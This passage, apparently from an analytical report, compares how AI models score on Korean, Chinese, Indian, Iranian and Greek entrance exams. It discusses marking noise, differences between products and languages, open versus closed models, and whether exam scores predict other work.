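2 × 3 / 17 = 0.35

That lowers the score from 450 to 449.6, which is what GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon got, so each probably missed just one question. The Claude models scored 449.3, which a model would get by missing two such questions, or one two-mark question in one of the three mathematics electives (2/3 = 0.67).

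If the key to one three-mark inquiry question were wrong, a perfect model would score 449.6 and could finish behind a model that had made the same mistake as the key. Such an error may be unlikely, because thousands of Korean candidates have a reason to find it, but a second run could also change one answer. The results are good evidence that all six models can answer almost everything on the paper, but they give almost no indication of which model is best.

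Disagreement between markers can have the same effect in the Gaokao. If one teacher's mark for a 60-mark essay has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 marks, the average of two teachers' marks has an error with a standard deviation of 1.4. For eight equally good essays, the highest and lowest averages would then typically be about 4 marks apart, which is the range the newspaper found. A standard deviation of 2 marks is 3.3% of the total, and English examiners differed by more than that on every English paper that Ofqual's researchers studied. The marks therefore don't show whether the eight essays differed in quality.

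The tie for first place is just as fragile. Spark X2 would have scored 710 and finished first alone if the teachers had accepted its university notation, unless Claude had also lost marks for a similar reason and would have regained them.

Even how far a model falls short of full marks can depend on who runs the test. On JEE Advanced 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 24 marks short in one test and 106 short in another.

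### The same paper, different products

Weaker models and different ways of using them produce much larger gaps. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026), published a day after the Korean exam, gives results for three AI products on the English reading and mathematics papers, marked with the official keys.

| Product | English, out of 28 | Mathematics, out of 46 |
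|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 |

ChatGPT gave only two wrong answers in mathematics but marked 12 others as unconfirmed. Perplexity skipped one question with a chart and another with a graph because it could not read them from the PDF. Claude also received garbled formulas, but it converted the pages to images and read those. It also wrote Python code to check two probability answers, which no candidate could do.

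Jung warns that this was not a controlled ranking, since the settings and tools differed. The results reflect how well each product could extract the questions from the file more than how well it could do the mathematics. That may be the more useful comparison for someone choosing a homework tool. The free ChatGPT left a quarter of the mathematics paper unconfirmed, which readers would not expect if they knew only that OpenAI's best model scored 450.

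Two models from one company can also differ. In *"아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, 김 (2026) gave the Korean language paper to OpenAI's Astra and to Luna, a faster and cheaper model. Astra scored 100, while Luna scored 88 with one elective and 83 with the other. Both answered all 17 reading questions correctly, including ones about computer memory and defamation law. Luna's mistakes included three grammar questions and two on a classical novel. On another question, Luna correctly explained that a presentation did not show a tourist route, then chose the option stating that it did.

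### Open models and questions with images

In late 2025, JEE Advanced separated open models from closed ones far better than other tests with images did. Mukherjee and Ghosh found that GPT-5 got 83.9% right on the seven years of papers in mmJEE-Eval, while the best open model, Llama 4 Maverick, got 50.9%. They compared these results with published scores on four other benchmarks, but the table leaves out one, CharXiv, because they list no score on it for either open model.

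| Test | GPT-5 | Qwen3 VL 235B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmJEE-Eval | 83.9% | 44.6% | 50.9% |
| MMMU | 84.2% | 78.7% | 73.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.4% | 68.1% | – |
| MathVista | 82.7% | 84.9% | 73.7% |

Qwen3 VL was 39 points behind GPT-5 on the JEE, but less than 6 behind on MMMU and slightly ahead on MathVista. Very hard tests can also narrow the gaps between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, GPT-5 scored 25% and open models 5% to 12%. The JEE questions were hard enough to cause mistakes, but the best models still got most of them right.

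The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Mukherjee and Ghosh ran the exam themselves but took the other scores from leaderboards, which may have used different prompts and settings. Still, the exam gap is too large for such differences to explain all of it.

GPT-5's lead over Maverick came partly from reading the page better and partly from solving the problems better. On the 2025 questions, it led by 36 points when both models received images, and by 20 points when both received only text extracted by another model, without the diagrams.

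Pyeon and colleagues also found that their models consistently did better on the Korean mathematics paper with text than with images. Geometry was the weakest area, at 77.7% on average. The fairly small open model gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 on that paper, so an open model can do well on text.

By November 2026, the gap between open and closed models looked much smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 438 on the Korean exam, 12 marks (less than 3% of the total) behind the leaders. The exams are too different for their scores to show how much open models had improved, but a gap from 2025 should not be used to describe open models now.

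### Hindi, Persian and Greek

Mukherjee and Ghosh counted how often each model got only the English or only the Hindi version of a 2025 question right.

| Model | Both right | Only English right | Only Hindi right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.3% | 19.5% | 10.0% |
| InternVL 3.5 30B | 4.4% | 22.8% | 6.0% |

Adding the columns gives Maverick 56% in English and 46% in Hindi, compared with 87% and 83% for GPT-5. Maverick trails by 31 points in English and 37 in Hindi, so most of the gap would remain in an English-only test.

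The Iranian doctoral entrance exams allow a similar comparison on harder material. Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad asked four models 433 engineering questions in the original Persian and in English translation. The models scored between 0.2 points lower and 2.5 points higher in English, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the data rule out a difference of more than five points either way. For Grok 4, the advantage in English could be as large as six points.

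Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, but these averages hide most of the changes because they went both ways and mostly cancelled out. The researchers ran each version only once, so some answers would probably have changed between two runs in the same language. On JEE Advanced, however, Maverick lost twice as many correct answers as it gained when the questions switched to Hindi.

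GPT-5 (79.9%) and Gemini (78.4%) scored about eight points higher overall on the Iranian exams than Grok (71.7%) and Claude (71.3%). Nearly all of that lead came from questions with figures, on which GPT-5 and Gemini scored 73% and 72%, and Grok and Claude 56% and 54%. On the other questions, all four models scored within three points of one another. The exams were written for people with master's degrees, but the models differed mostly in their ability to read circuit diagrams and waveforms.

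Web search may have raised the scores. The researchers accessed all four models through Perplexity and left its search feature on, so a model could have looked up a published answer. They ran the test in October 2025, using exams from 2024 and 2025.

Kyriazi and colleagues used papers from Greece's university entrance exams to test whether further training in one language can make up for a model's small size. The model they tested, KriKri, is based on Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training in Greek, and has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They compared it with Llama and two larger models.

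| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | KriKri 8B | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek language, closed | 83% | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| History, open | 44% | 69% | 66% | 63% |
| Physics, open | 21% | 51% | 71% | 75% |
| Mathematics, open | 19% | 61% | 92% | 93% |

KriKri matched or beat models three to four times its size in Greek and history but was far behind in physics and mathematics. Its lead on the closed Greek questions is probably only three questions, since all four percentages are multiples of 1/30. KriKri's large gains over Llama may not come only from the Greek training, because it was also trained to follow instructions and the version of Llama used for comparison may not have been.

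The language model Gemma 3 27B marked the open answers. It sometimes gave a wrong answer a quarter of the marks for effort, which would help the weakest models most. The ranking of the models was much the same on the 2026 exam papers, which the researchers have kept private so that future models can't train on them. None of these four models came close to full marks, so the Greek exams can still measure progress in small models that a school could run on its own computers.

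### Finding and fixing mistakes

When a model's first answers are nearly all correct, exam questions can still test other skills. Mukherjee and Ghosh tested whether models could check their own work, as candidates do at the end of an exam. They showed each model a wrong solution it had written and asked whether the solution contained an error. If the model found one, they asked the model to correct it.

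GPT-5 noticed an error in 19.9% of its wrong solutions and fixed 5.2%. Llama 4 Scout noticed 72.9% and fixed 3.5%. A model that called every solution wrong would detect 100% of errors, so Scout's higher rate doesn't mean it was better at checking. Judging this skill would require also showing the models their correct solutions and counting the false alarms.

The 5.2% also doesn't fit the rest of the results. GPT-5 got 16.1% of the questions wrong, so fixing 5.2% of those would raise its score by 0.8 points, but Mukherjee and Ghosh report a rise of 2.4 points, from 83.9% to 86.3%. Either gain is small compared with what GPT-5 achieved by starting from scratch. Seeing its earlier solution may have made GPT-5 more likely to repeat the same mistake.

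### Do the scores predict other work?

Across models of very different ability, exam scores correlate with scores on other tests. Mukherjee and Ghosh list scores on both mmJEE-Eval and MMMU for 16 models, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.90. The rank correlation between mmJEE-Eval and MathVista is 0.67, based on the 14 of these models for which they list MathVista scores.

These correlations depend heavily on the weak models. Among the five strongest models on the exam, the rank correlation with MMMU is only 0.40. Five models are too few to estimate it well, but it should be lower among models with nearly equal scores, because small differences in prompts or luck can change their order on either test. MMMU also consists of questions with known answers, so even a high correlation would not show that exam scores predict performance at work.

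김 compares GPT-6 Astra and Luna on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra solved 95% and Luna 59.3%, so the model with the better exam score also did better on the puzzles. At the medium setting, however, Luna solved only 18.1%. That drop of 41 points is larger than the 36-point gap between the two models, so an exam score can hardly predict a puzzle score unless the reasoning settings are comparable.

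According to 김, OpenAI designed Luna for quick, repetitive office jobs, such as copying dates and amounts from thousands of invoices into a table. It designed Astra for jobs such as finding out why a month's accounts don't balance, which can involve spotting a missing or duplicate transaction. The article reports no test of either job, so it doesn't show whether a model that scores 83 on the Korean paper would also make more mistakes with invoices than a higher-scoring one.
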